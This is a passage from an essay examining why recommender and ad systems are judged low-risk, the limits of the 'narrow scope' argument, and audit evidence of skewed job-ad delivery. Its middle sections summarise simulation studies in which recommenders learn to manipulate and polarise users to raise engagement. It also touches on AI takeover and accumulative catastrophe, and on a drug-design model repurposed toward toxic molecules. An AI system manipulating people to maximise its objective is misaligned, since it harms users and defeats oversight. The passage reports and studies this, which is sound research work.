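Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, report a similar tendency to leave responsibility to users and to experts in the field where the system is used. They interviewed 17 people from organisations such as start-ups and a city government. Three worked at shopping and recommendation companies, which makes the finding more relevant to recommender systems, but Hopkins and Booth describe a trend across their interviews and don't attribute it to those three in particular.

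An engineer could understandably apply this reasoning to a feed, since nobody has to watch a recommended video and the user makes the final choice. But the user is less able to judge a recommendation than a doctor, who has medical training and a patient to examine. The user doesn't know what the system left out or why it chose the rest.

### Responsibility for one component

A large recommender has many parts, and an engineer may feel responsible for only one of them. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) supports this idea with interviews of 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. Software engineers usually divide a large program into self-contained modules, so that someone can work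 on one without knowing the details of the others, and Widder and Nafus argue that this habit also shapes how engineers think about responsibility.

One interviewee compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making machines whose customer uses them to make gun barrels. He said that he did not make the guns and did not know how he could stop the harm. Another interviewee built demonstrations of machine translation out of existing components. He knew that translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know that too, and he placed the final responsibility on the client who deployed the system. He seemed to regard these as plain facts about how the work was organised, and Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses.

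The people who work on the recommender described earlier could divide responsibility in a similar way. Suppose a feed promotes a dangerous stunt. The team that runs the candidate generator could say that it only selected a few hundred possible videos. The team that trains the ranking model could say that it correctly predicted how many people would watch. The managers who chose the weights could say that they never saw the video. Each statement might be true even though the feed showed the stunt to millions of people.

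This is an inference, because Widder and Nafus focused on work outside the biggest companies that build and run their own products. Yan's study supports it only in part. One engineer in the study said that each module of a recommender needed different work to remove bias, and separate teams handled law, data and fairness. This shows that the work is divided, but not that the engineers reject responsibility for the result.

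However, Widder and Nafus also found that interviewees believed they had more control over a system's effects as its range of uses narrowed. Someone who writes a general tool may never learn what people do with it, while someone who builds a finished product knows its purpose. The technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients was confident that nobody could accidentally use his app in a different way, and his company could decide which customers to accept. By the same reasoning, the builders of a feed should know more about its effects than the builders of a language model do.

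Feeling in control can make people more careful, but it can also make a system seem safer than it is. The technical lead was relieved that programme managers dealt with customers so he did not have to. He said his company had met most of its current customers in person but could not keep doing so as it grew. A platform with a billion users cannot get to know them that way.

Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* reviews earlier research and lists modularity as one of four common barriers to responsible AI. The others are the perception that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture.

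### One bad recommendation costs little

A dull video wastes a few seconds of a user's time, and users scroll past most recommendations. An engineer who inspects a sample of outputs will see many errors that seem to have hurt nobody, and could reasonably conclude that a typical error is harmless.

None of these interview studies quotes a recommender engineer arguing that the risk is low because people can ignore a bad recommendation. That argument is a plausible inference from how the product works, and a single decision usually does little harm. But people can also be harmed by what the system doesn't show. A seller can lose sales because their products are never recommended, and a jobseeker can miss a suitable job because they never see the advertisement for it.

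### Engagement is easier to measure than harm

The next explanation, which has better evidence from recommender engineers themselves, is that a recommender records clicks and watch time automatically, but somebody has to design any measure of unfairness. The engineers in Yan's study usually started with measures from their earlier projects, chosen partly by intuition. Half of them had trouble reusing their company's older measures because nobody had explained them properly. One engineer could find old code and comments but, without knowing the background, could not tell whether they were safe to use. By the end of a typical project, a team had written more than five new measures.

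Even with a good measure, engineers may lack the data to apply it. Most users interact with only a tiny fraction of the available items, and there may be thousands of groups to compare. Two engineers said they could not possibly check every group.

Testing before launch also misses problems, because stored data cannot fully show how real users will respond. The engineers searched for bias beforehand but often found more after launch, and one described biases as "hiding behind the systems that we built".

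Yan's participants expected to find hidden biases, so they did not assume that a dashboard of engagement figures with no sign of harm meant there was none. For them, the lack of measurements seems to explain why fairness got little attention, but not why anyone would believe a recommender was safe. Colleagues who never look for bias may well assume there is no harm, but these interviews cannot confirm it.

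The risk engineers could see clearly was to the product. One was reluctant to use ready-made methods for reducing unfairness on a live system because a large drop in the model's performance would be "a disaster". Engineers can see such a drop on the dashboard the same day, but they may never see an improvement in fairness there.

### What managers reward

The interviews show that work on ethics can bring little reward. According to Yan and colleagues, managers did not give fairness problems priority when they evaluated a project's results. People often say that engineers win promotion by launching new features and gain little by preventing harm, but none of these studies tested the claim about promotion by following anyone's career.

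Widder and Nafus heard similar accounts from engineers who worked on other systems. One said his normal week included no time to think about responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Another thought his company was too focused on growth for ethics to be a big concern. Some feared that discussing ethics with every customer would drive business away. Ethics work that did not fit neatly into a technical task often went to contractors or lower-status team members.

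Such incentives can reduce the time that engineers spend on harm without changing what they think about it. The incentives might also change engineers' opinions over time, because it is uncomfortable to believe that your product is dangerous while your employer gives you no time to fix it. To test that, researchers would need to interview the same engineers over several years.

### Familiar products and frightening ones

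Recommenders may also seem safe because they are familiar. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described two qualities that make a hazard seem riskier to the public. One is dread, which is strongest when a hazard seems uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. Nuclear reactors ranked high on both. A video feed causes little dread and is part of daily life, so it would probably seem less risky than an AI system that might help someone make a biological weapon.

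Slovic's pattern may not apply to engineers, because it held for laypeople, while experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths per year more closely. An engineer who judged by deaths would probably still call a feed low-risk, because a death can rarely be traced to a recommendation. That judgment would not depend on familiarity, but it would leave out nonfatal harms. Some effects of a feed are also slow and hard to observe, which should make it more worrying to the public.

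News coverage may also influence how practitioners compare risks. In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velázquez (2025) recalls teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, where some practitioners were most concerned about artificial general intelligence and competition with China. Others argued for focusing on more immediate problems, such as bias and overreliance on AI. Their disagreement often mirrored opposing stories in the media. She argues that personal experience, organisational norms and media coverage all shape what practitioners count as harm, and she cites *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) for evidence that demographic background influences how people perceive ethical concerns and act on them.

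Her paper is a plan for a survey and interviews and has no results yet. The study will focus on generative AI, so it may not reach people who build feeds. If she is right, an engineer whose idea of dangerous AI comes from stories about superintelligence might think a recommender is harmless simply because it doesn't resemble the machines in those stories.

### Failing to imagine other people's lives

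Builders can also miss harm because they don't imagine how people unlike them will use a product. In a 2020 paper on how to anticipate harm when developing AI, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford called this a failure of imagination. They argued that research on harm relied on a small range of examples and paid too little attention to the variety of people affected, including those who never use the system. They did not test their argument on engineers who build recommender systems.

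Hopkins and Booth describe a shopping and recommendation start-up whose leaders believed that customers looked first at wedding dresses, then at honeymoon travel, and later at products for raising children. The leaders wanted to predict when someone was starting on this path so that the company could choose suitable content, but the technical team could not find the pattern in the data. An executive thought that the team lacked some of the information it needed, but also suspected that the path was less common than the leaders had assumed.

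Nobody appears to have been hurt, because the prediction never worked. If the team had built a crude version anyway, the company might have shown baby products to people who could not have children or did not want them. The leaders' assumption would have seemed harmless to anyone whose own life fit it.

Larger companies have a similar problem. Holstein and colleagues found that teams often struggled to anticipate which groups and kinds of unfairness they needed to consider. The engineers in Yan's study based their first tests on their own experience, which makes familiar kinds of bias easier to find. They then relied on user feedback to discover the rest. That can work, but only after the system has affected people, and it favours those who complain.

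### Engineers who worry but cannot do much

Some engineers do have ethical concerns about advertising. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them. The survey, which ran from May to August 2022, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had been asked to work on. Thirteen respondents described concerns about advertising, making it the third most common concern after military work (17) and privacy (14).

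Many of these concerns involved ordinary marketing software. One engineer had worked on a way to get around spam filters, and another on a shop that falsely told customers that a product was almost sold out. A few involved machine learning. One engineer's employer wanted a vision system to classify people by demographic group for marketing, which the engineer considered inherently racist and sexist. A contractor at a marketing consultancy had to build a model that would find customers likely to take on debts they could not afford.

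Widder and colleagues found that what happened to a concern depended on its scope. Companies could often fix a bug without changing their goals. When one engineer reported a possible error in a safety simulation for lifting cranes, the company investigated extensively and found a data entry mistake. Objecting to a product or to the company's whole business was much harder.

An engineer at a payday lender saw no real ethical problem in the company's fraud prevention but objected to the lending itself. He felt that raising this concern would amount to asking the founders to close the company. If asked only about the narrow system he worked on, he might truthfully have called it low-risk. Engineers could make the same distinction between an ad ranker and the advertisers it serves.

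Money and immigration status also kept people quiet. Some respondents had families to support. One interviewee explained that Indian workers on American H-1B visas who lose their jobs may have to find another very quickly or leave the country. Others feared bad references. One engineer objected to a feature that could wrongly deny people insurance, and resigned after a manager threatened to fire them.

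Engineers can get into trouble for speaking openly, so their companies may not know how worried they are. One researcher had ethical concerns about a project to identify people from their faces. He persuaded his managers to switch to checking whether two pictures showed the same person, partly by arguing that the team lacked the staff for the harder task. Someone who later read the project's records might see only a staffing decision. The engineer who had to get around spam filters deliberately built a poor version and may have looked bad at the job.

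The survey deliberately attracted people with ethical concerns, so it cannot show how common such concerns are. A broader 2024 survey suggests that they are not rare. More than half of its 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). These were developers in general, so their regrets may not have involved recommendation or advertising.

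Most of the recommender engineers in Yan's study could turn down advice from the fairness team, but they did not necessarily have the time to make a large improvement. An engineer might decline a request because the harm seemed small, or because no manager would approve six weeks of work on it, and someone outside the company would not be able to tell which.

### When the low rating is a reasoned judgment

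Some engineers who rate a system as low-risk have thought about it carefully. The engineers in Yan's study sometimes weighed the likely effect of a fairness problem against the work needed to solve it. They could not solve every problem at once, so they had to choose between them even when solving one would not make another worse. Leaving the smallest until last is a sensible use of limited time.

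Trying to fix a recommender can also do harm. Yan and colleagues cite studies in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations to less biased ones, even when they knew about the bias. According to another study they cite, showing creators to people outside their usual audience can expose the creators to harassment. An engineer who knows this might leave a ranking alone because the alternatives look worse.

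Developers in Vakkuri's study had also taken steps to reduce risk before accepting what remained. The team behind the medical system had removed some functions to make it more predictable, and its developer said they had so far been able to explain every faulty result. A developer at a consulting firm aimed to design a system whose wrong decisions would do no harm, and another at a vehicle company wanted one that would cause less harm than people do in the same situation. These developers had at least asked what would happen if their systems failed, although they may still have missed effects on society.

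How much weight to give an engineer's low risk rating depends on what the engineer has checked. The engineers in Yan's study had trouble measuring even how fairly their systems treated different groups. An engineer in their position could have good reasons to think most errors do little damage and still have no reliable estimate of the total damage.

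## Does a limited task limit the harm a system can do?

People can judge a narrow system to be low-risk because it has only one job, without any figures on the harm it does. A video recommender can't empty a bank account or write a computer virus, so its worst mistakes seem likely to be minor. This argument from scope is a good reason to doubt that a recommender could cause a sudden catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence about a system's total damage or about damage that builds up slowly.

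### The argument from scope

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Each error is small. A system that only orders videos can, at worst, show someone a bad video.
2. The effects can be reversed. The next feed can be better, and engineers can quickly restore an earlier version of the model.
3. The system has no goals beyond its task. It does not seek money, influence or its own survival.
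4. People can correct the system or switch it off.

The argument is stronger than any one of these premises because if one fails, the others can still limit the harm. If an error is large, people may still be able to reverse it. If they cannot, they can at least switch the system off before the error happens again, and the system will not resist.

But the premises can also be false at the same time. When a ranker has a billion users, its small errors affect many people, and it probably also earns so much that its owner would be reluctant to switch it off. If a change is too slow for anyone to notice, nobody will correct or reverse it.

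### Tool AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI use similar reasoning to propose a safer alternative. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of superintelligent machines. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Karnofsky agreed that a general AI that acted on its own goals would be dangerous, but thought that nobody needed to build one and that people could build "tool AI" instead. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which he points out that Google Maps has no "utility", or measure of success, to maximise.

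In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing very capable AI as a single rational mind with a goal. He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many systems each provide a service by performing tasks. Together they could do almost anything, although no single system would have to. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he described agents as useful products of this technology but not central to it.

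The physicist Anthony Aguirre turned the idea into a policy proposal in 2025. He wants to prevent the development of AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, while people continue to build other kinds as tools. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he lists an auction bidding bot among the least problematic systems because it is autonomous but neither general nor extremely capable. However, he claims only that tools are not inherently unsafe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He also warns about addictive feeds and says that society's failure to control them so far "does not bode well". He argues that people can probably manage tools, which does not support the claim that a feed does little harm.

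A feed also fits Karnofsky's description less well than a map does. A driver can check a map's proposed route against the road signs before turning, but a feed affects the user as soon as a video appears. Aguirre says in Keep The Future Human that people should make the important decisions themselves, and that any autonomous system should come with a guarantee that gives a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Nobody approves each feed, and a platform could estimate the probability of a server failure much more easily than the probability of harm to users.

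In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern lists other ways a tool might be unsafe. People can misuse it, for example, or its answers might manipulate users into asking easier questions. Recommenders might similarly push people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

### Small errors and large totals

The following invented figures compare a video ranker with a model that helps doctors to make diagnoses.

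| | Video ranker | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 50 billion | 1,000 |
| Decisions that cause a loss | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Cost of each loss | $100 | $10,000 |
| Losses per day | 5,000 | 10 |
| Aggregate harm per day | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Per-decision harm | $0.00001 | $100 |

On average, one decision by the medical model does ten million times as much harm as one by the ranker, yet the ranker does five times as much harm per day because it makes far more decisions. At the same error rate, the ranker would do less daily harm than the medical model only if it made fewer than 10 billion decisions a day. The same code could therefore be low-risk at a start-up and do serious harm on a large platform.

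The ranker's harm is also harder to find. A hospital could ask doctors to check all 1,000 of the medical model's decisions. One person checking one decision per second would need almost 1,600 years to check the decisions the ranker makes in a day. A random sample of 100,000 of them would have only about a 1% chance of including any that caused a loss. An engineer could check such a sample, honestly report that every error in it was trivial, and miss a problem that costs users $500,000 a day.

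The total also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. The ranker causes losses of $182.5 million a year, or about 18 cents per person if they are spread evenly over a billion users. If they all fall on one million people with a gambling problem, those people lose an average of about $180 each. The per-decision figure is the same in both cases.

### When one fault affects everyone

The calculation so far assumes that errors happen independently. If they do, chance hardly changes the daily total, and the ranker would cause roughly 4,860 to 5,140 losses on about 95% of days.

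Suppose instead that the ranker causes no losses on 999 days out of 1,000, but a faulty update causes five million losses on the remaining day. The average is still 5,000 losses a day, and the harm per decision is the same. But that day, five million people lose $100 each, for a total of $500 million. They all need help at once, and whoever normally handles complaints or refunds can't keep up.

Testing is also less likely to reveal the problem. If the bad days come at random, a two-week A/B test has only about a 1.4% chance of including one, so a team could run dozens of tests and conclude that the system had never hurt anyone.

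If a thousand hospitals use the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Human decisions usually have some protection against this, because doctors who make their own judgments will make different mistakes, and one may catch an error that another missed. The danger comes from the number of people who depend on one system, whether that system is narrow or general.

### Benefits and alternatives

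The total harm a system does is not enough to judge whether it should exist, because the total leaves out the benefits. If each of the ranker's 50 billion decisions were worth a tenth of a cent to the user, the benefits would come to $50 million a day, a hundred times the losses. Whether the ranker should exist would still be an open question if most users got the benefits and a vulnerable few bore the losses.

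The ranker's losses also need to be compared with those of whatever would replace it, such as showing the newest videos first. If that order caused a loss in one decision out of 8 million, there would be 6,250 losses a day, so the ranker would prevent 1,250 of them. If it caused a loss in one out of 20 million, there would be 2,500 a day, so the ranker would cause 2,500 more than the alternative. A company that reports only the ranker's 5,000 losses has not shown whether the ranker makes people better or worse off.

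No way of ordering a feed is neutral. Luke Thorburn, a researcher quoted in Computing's *Social media*, points out that reverse chronological order is itself an algorithm. It favours people who post often over those who post less but more thoughtfully. Ranking can also help users find what they want among millions of posts.

The medical model should also be compared with what would happen without it. It causes ten losses a day, but if doctors would cause twenty without it, switching it off would double the harm. A system that does a lot of harm per decision needs careful checking, but people wouldn't necessarily be safer without it.

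### Can a recommender change its users?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell challenged the premise that a narrow system has no goals beyond its task, which seems almost true by definition. He argued that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks can succeed by changing users' tastes as well as by satisfying them. Predictable users are easier to please, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may learn to make people more extreme. Russell wrote as if this had already happened on social media, and included the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

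A recommender could learn to change users' political views without being given a political goal, as long as its training method rewards whatever increases clicks, including changes in the users themselves. Researchers have built simulations to find out when this might happen.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that whether a limited task limits harm can depend on how engineers train the system. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it later receives. For example, a recommender can make more accurate predictions by modelling its users better, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

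Krueger's team started with a tiny test in which a program had to guess two random numbers. Both had an average of zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other completely predictable in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way, which adjusts each guess according to its own error, almost never exploited this loophole.

The team then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often exploited the loophole, especially in large populations. Copies that happened to use it scored better later, so the training selected them.

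The team also built a simple model of a news site. At each step, a user arrived, the recommender chose a type of article for the top position, and the user clicked on something. In the model, seeing a topic at the top increased users' interest in it, and users were more likely to return the more the top article interested them. The recommender's only objective was to predict clicks accurately.

Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but their users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically shrinking to a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the extra change by regularly moving each recommender to a different copy of the site, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the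 small tests but not on the simulated news site.

The team had changed the training method but not the goal. An engineer who knows that a ranker's goal is to predict clicks does not yet know how it will predict them.

### Long-term engagement

Developers have traditionally designed most recommenders to get an immediate response, such as a click on the next video. Some platforms now use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from the rewards that follow, including delayed ones. Such a recommender might show a less appealing video now if that leads to more viewing later.

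In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and gave all users similar starting tastes. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, an assumption the team adapted from economics.

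The team measured engagement and then estimated how much users with different tastes would have valued the chosen items. One measure used users' initial tastes. Another used the tastes they would have developed after seeing random recommendations, which the team treated as a rough approximation of natural change.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
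|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users eventually chose items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-term recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less. So a system can change people even when its training doesn't reward planning ahead.

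The penalty largely prevented the unwanted change, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

An ordinary dashboard would not have shown the problem. Carroll's team points out that engagement measures give no weight to users' existing tastes, so a recommender could completely replace those tastes and still appear to be doing well. The team also tested a way to predict such changes before launch, by training a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. In simulation, the model predicted users' changing tastes almost as well as a method that knew the simulation's rules.

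### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders of political news. They use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase engagement over time. They define it by comparing the recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real one is exploiting user tampering.

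Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a program that made 30 recommendations to each of five types of user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. When users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

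The program earned a reward for each click. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, and most of the second quarter showing articles from the other side. In the second half it mainly showed articles that the user, now more partisan, was likely to click on. It did the same to partisan users it had not been trained on. Centrists did not become more partisan in the simulation, so the program mostly showed them centrist articles.

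A rough calculation, with an invented rate of polarisation, illustrates how recommending right-wing articles to the strong-left user might increase total clicks. Suppose seven such articles raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to 75%. Showing them instead of left-wing articles loses about 2.1 clicks, but the higher chance adds about 5.3 clicks over the next 15 recommendations.

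Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a much simpler method earned nearly as much reward. It made random recommendations for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had received the most clicks per article. This may have polarised some users by accident. Although this alternative was available, the program still learned the manipulative strategy every time the team retrained it.

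### From simulations to real feeds

All three teams built the effect on users into their simulations, so their results show what training can do if people are easy to change. They don't show how easily real people change, or that real recommenders manipulate them. Carroll's team deliberately chose conditions in which a long-term recommender would manipulate users, and said nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans called their simulation highly abstracted.

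Real systems may not learn such strategies, partly because showing people what they already like is easier than changing what they like. Users also ignore most recommendations, so a system would have difficulty identifying which of last month's changed someone's taste. The reward for changing tastes might be too small and too delayed to affect training.

Large platforms have enormous amounts of data, and Carroll and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning for recommendations at YouTube and Meta. Even with short-term rankers, choosing between versions by A/B test might favor those that change what users want to watch. A team that repeatedly keeps the version with more watch time after two weeks is selecting in a way similar to population-based training. This is only a possibility, since none of the three simulations included A/B tests.

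Russell has good grounds for saying that click-maximising systems can have an incentive to change their users, but these studies do not support his claim that social media algorithms have already damaged democracy in this way. The studies do weaken the premise about goals, because changing the user may be one way to do the task. A recommender with a narrow goal can have broad effects if that goal depends on how people behave.

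### Effects that outlast the system

Many of a narrow system's mistakes are easy to reverse. If a fraud detector wrongly blocks a payment, the bank can release it, and a user who gets a dull video can choose another. But a ranking model's effects on its users can be harder to undo. If a company restores last month's model, some users will already have left, as they did in Krueger's simulated news site, and the rest may have new habits, which will shape the next model's training data.

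People who make content adapt as well. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. The essay attributes such problems to both platform design and human behaviour, so changing the algorithm might not be enough to fix them. Politicians could remain uncivil after the ranking changed, and voters might have come to expect incivility.

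Slow changes like these are central to a different account of catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI might cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI does this in one sudden event, such as a takeover. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken political institutions, the economy and public trust, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

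The argument from scope is much stronger for decisive risk than for accumulative risk. A video ranker is very unlikely to take over the world, but it could contribute to an accumulative catastrophe if it spread misinformation or made people trust each other less. Kasirzadeh includes manipulation, misinformation and loss of trust among the harms that could accumulate. Each system might be responsible for only a tiny part of the harm, so every team could be right that its own product would never destroy a society.

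But this is a hypothesis, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is or how much damage a society can take before it becomes fragile. Societies also repair themselves by passing laws, changing habits, and replacing old institutions. Without a way to measure whether the damage is growing faster than the repairs, nobody can tell how much a particular recommender adds to the risk of collapse. The hypothesis gives researchers a reason to track slow harms across many systems, but it does not show that recommenders are an existential threat.

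### Switching off a profitable system

The obstacles to switching off a ranker are commercial; the system itself cannot prevent an engineer from doing it. Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024, according to its annual report, and the company's recommenders and ad systems affect how much advertising people see and click on. Meta could replace its rankers with a list of the newest posts, but it would probably lose a lot of money.

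The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) explains that companies that depend on advertising benefit from maximising clicks, shares and views in the current week or quarter, and that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in use.

A system is hardest to correct when its harmful behaviour is also what makes money. In Carroll's simulation, penalising the long-term recommender for changing people's tastes reduced its engagement by almost a third. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a less manipulative method did about as well as the manipulative one, so a company could have corrected the problem with little loss. The two simulations measured different things, and neither can show how much a real platform would lose.

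People can also come to rely on narrow systems that earn nothing directly. If a bank switches off its fraud detector, criminals may empty customers' accounts. If a hospital switches off a system that warns of deteriorating patients, nurses may be watching patients less closely than they did before they had it. To keep the option of switching a system off, an organisation needs a working alternative and staff who still know how to use it.

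### Recommenders built on generative models

The distinction between narrow and general systems has become less clear as companies build recommenders with methods from large language models. The design of X's feed ranker, for example, comes from the Grok-1 language model. He, Heldt and colleagues describe another example, from YouTube, in *PLUM* (2025). They started with a pretrained language model and gave each video a short code that the model could treat like a word. After further training on YouTube data, the model could generate the codes of videos a user might want to watch.

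*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A single generative model replaces the usual sequence of a candidate generator and a ranker, and produces a whole list of videos at once. A second model predicts how users would respond to different lists, and the first is trained to favour those with better predicted responses. In a live test, the system increased watch time by 1.6%.

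*Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, a November 2025 engineering post, describes a large model that Meta trains on user behaviour and advertising data at a scale comparable to that of large language models. Meta uses it to improve hundreds of smaller models that choose ads.

All these systems are narrow by the usual test, because they only choose videos, posts or ads. A YouTube user cannot ask the recommender to write a computer virus, even if it began as a model that could write code. But "narrow" now describes how a company uses the model rather than what the model could do. The same model might become general-purpose without much new training if the company connected it to a chat window or let it send messages.

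The new designs also affect some of the argument's premises. If hundreds of models learn from one large model, a single fault could reach all of them. Replacing several components with one may make it harder to find which part caused a bad recommendation. Training that directly rewards the user responses a model predicts raises the same questions as the simulations, although rewarding one good list is very different from planning to change someone's opinions over several months.

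Sharing a design with a chatbot does not by itself make a recommender dangerous. The recommender still chooses from a library of existing items, and engineers can still compare its predictions with what users did next.

That limit disappears when the system also creates the content. Companies already offer advertisers tools that write several versions of an ad and test which one works best. Keep The Future Human predicts that today's addictive feeds will become AI-generated content designed to be compulsive for a particular person. Such a system would still have only one task, keeping someone watching, but nobody could list in advance what it might show.

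### Dangers that general systems add

The best reply to these criticisms is that general-purpose systems have most of the same problems and others too. A popular chatbot makes a huge number of decisions, can repeat one fault everywhere and may earn too much for its owner to switch it off. It can also do things its developers never planned for, because people can ask it for anything from a recipe or a legal letter to help with a cyberattack.

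Aguirre describes one such danger in Keep The Future Human. A criminal with enough money could already hire chemists to make a weapon, but would have trouble finding and persuading them. A capable general system might provide the same expertise on request. A feed ranker of any size can't do this, though it might recommend a dangerous video that someone else has made.

General systems can also combine abilities. One that can write code, use websites and make plans might carry out a long series of steps without supervision, while a video recommender can only pick the next video. It is therefore sensible to demand more protection against sudden catastrophe from the makers of general systems, even if some recommenders cause more harm now.

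A limited task limits the harm that most narrow systems can do, but not all. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a model whose only task was to design molecules, normally for new medicines. The model was set to avoid toxic molecules, but as an experiment the research team reversed that one setting so that it favoured them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 designs that met the team's criteria, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The team did not make any of them, and turning a design into a weapon would take further expertise and equipment.

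## What harm have recommendation and advertising systems been shown to cause?

Research on live platforms has confirmed some harms that simulations had only suggested. Advertising systems deliver job and housing ads unevenly by sex and race even when the advertiser hasn't asked them to, and changes to a feed can make people slightly more hostile to their political opponents. It is harder to judge whether feeds damage young people's mental health. A jury found that two platforms harmed one young woman, but both companies have appealed, and most of the other large cases have settled.

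The evidence for these findings varies widely in strength. Experiments that assign people to groups at random, such as A/B tests, can show what caused a difference. An audit tests a live system from outside, often with experiments. A civil jury decides whether a claim about particular people is more likely true than not. Internal documents draw on data that outsiders can't see, but they may contain rough estimates, and journalists may see only some of them. An allegation is a claim that no court or researcher has tested, and it stays untested if the parties settle.

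### Who sees a job advertisement

A job ad may reach mostly men because the advertiser targeted men. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ruled out targeting as an explanation by running their own Facebook ads, at a cost of more than $8,500. They gave the ads they were comparing the same target audience and varied the budget or the content, so any large difference in who saw the ads had to come from ad delivery.

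Changing only the budget of one ad shifted its audience from more than 55% male when the budget was very low to less than 45% male when it was high. This fits the theory that other advertisers compete harder for women, so low-budget ads lose the auctions to reach them.

The ad's content made a much larger difference. Bodybuilding ads could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and cosmetics ads one that was over 90% female. Hip-hop ads could reach an audience that was over 85% Black, and country music ads one that was over 80% white. The picture had a particularly strong influence. When the team combined text aimed at men with a picture aimed at women, the ad went mainly to women.

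Users' reactions could have caused this, if men clicked more on the bodybuilding ad and the system learned from their clicks. To test this, the team made some of the pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. The ads with "male" and "female" pictures still reached different audiences, so Facebook had probably classified the pictures automatically and predicted who would like them before anyone responded.

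Ads for real jobs and homes also reached skewed audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached one that was about 51% Black.

Ali and colleagues warn that these figures describe only their own ads, which they had asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. If more men than women are qualified for lumber work, some of the skew might reflect qualifications, which US law treats differently from sex.

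*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for two delivery driving jobs that required similar qualifications. One was at the pizza chain Domino's, where most drivers were men, and the other was at the grocery service Instacart, where most were women. On Facebook, the Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, but the team found no such skew on LinkedIn. Differences in qualifications therefore can't fully explain the skew on Facebook, and an ad system doesn't have to repeat the existing division of jobs between the sexes.

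*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reviews this research and finds similar patterns going back to 2015, when Datta and colleagues found that women saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. None of the audits described here checked whether people who missed an ad missed a job as a result. The audits show that people had unequal access to information about jobs, but they don't measure how much income or how many homes people lost.

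### What the settlement with Meta changed

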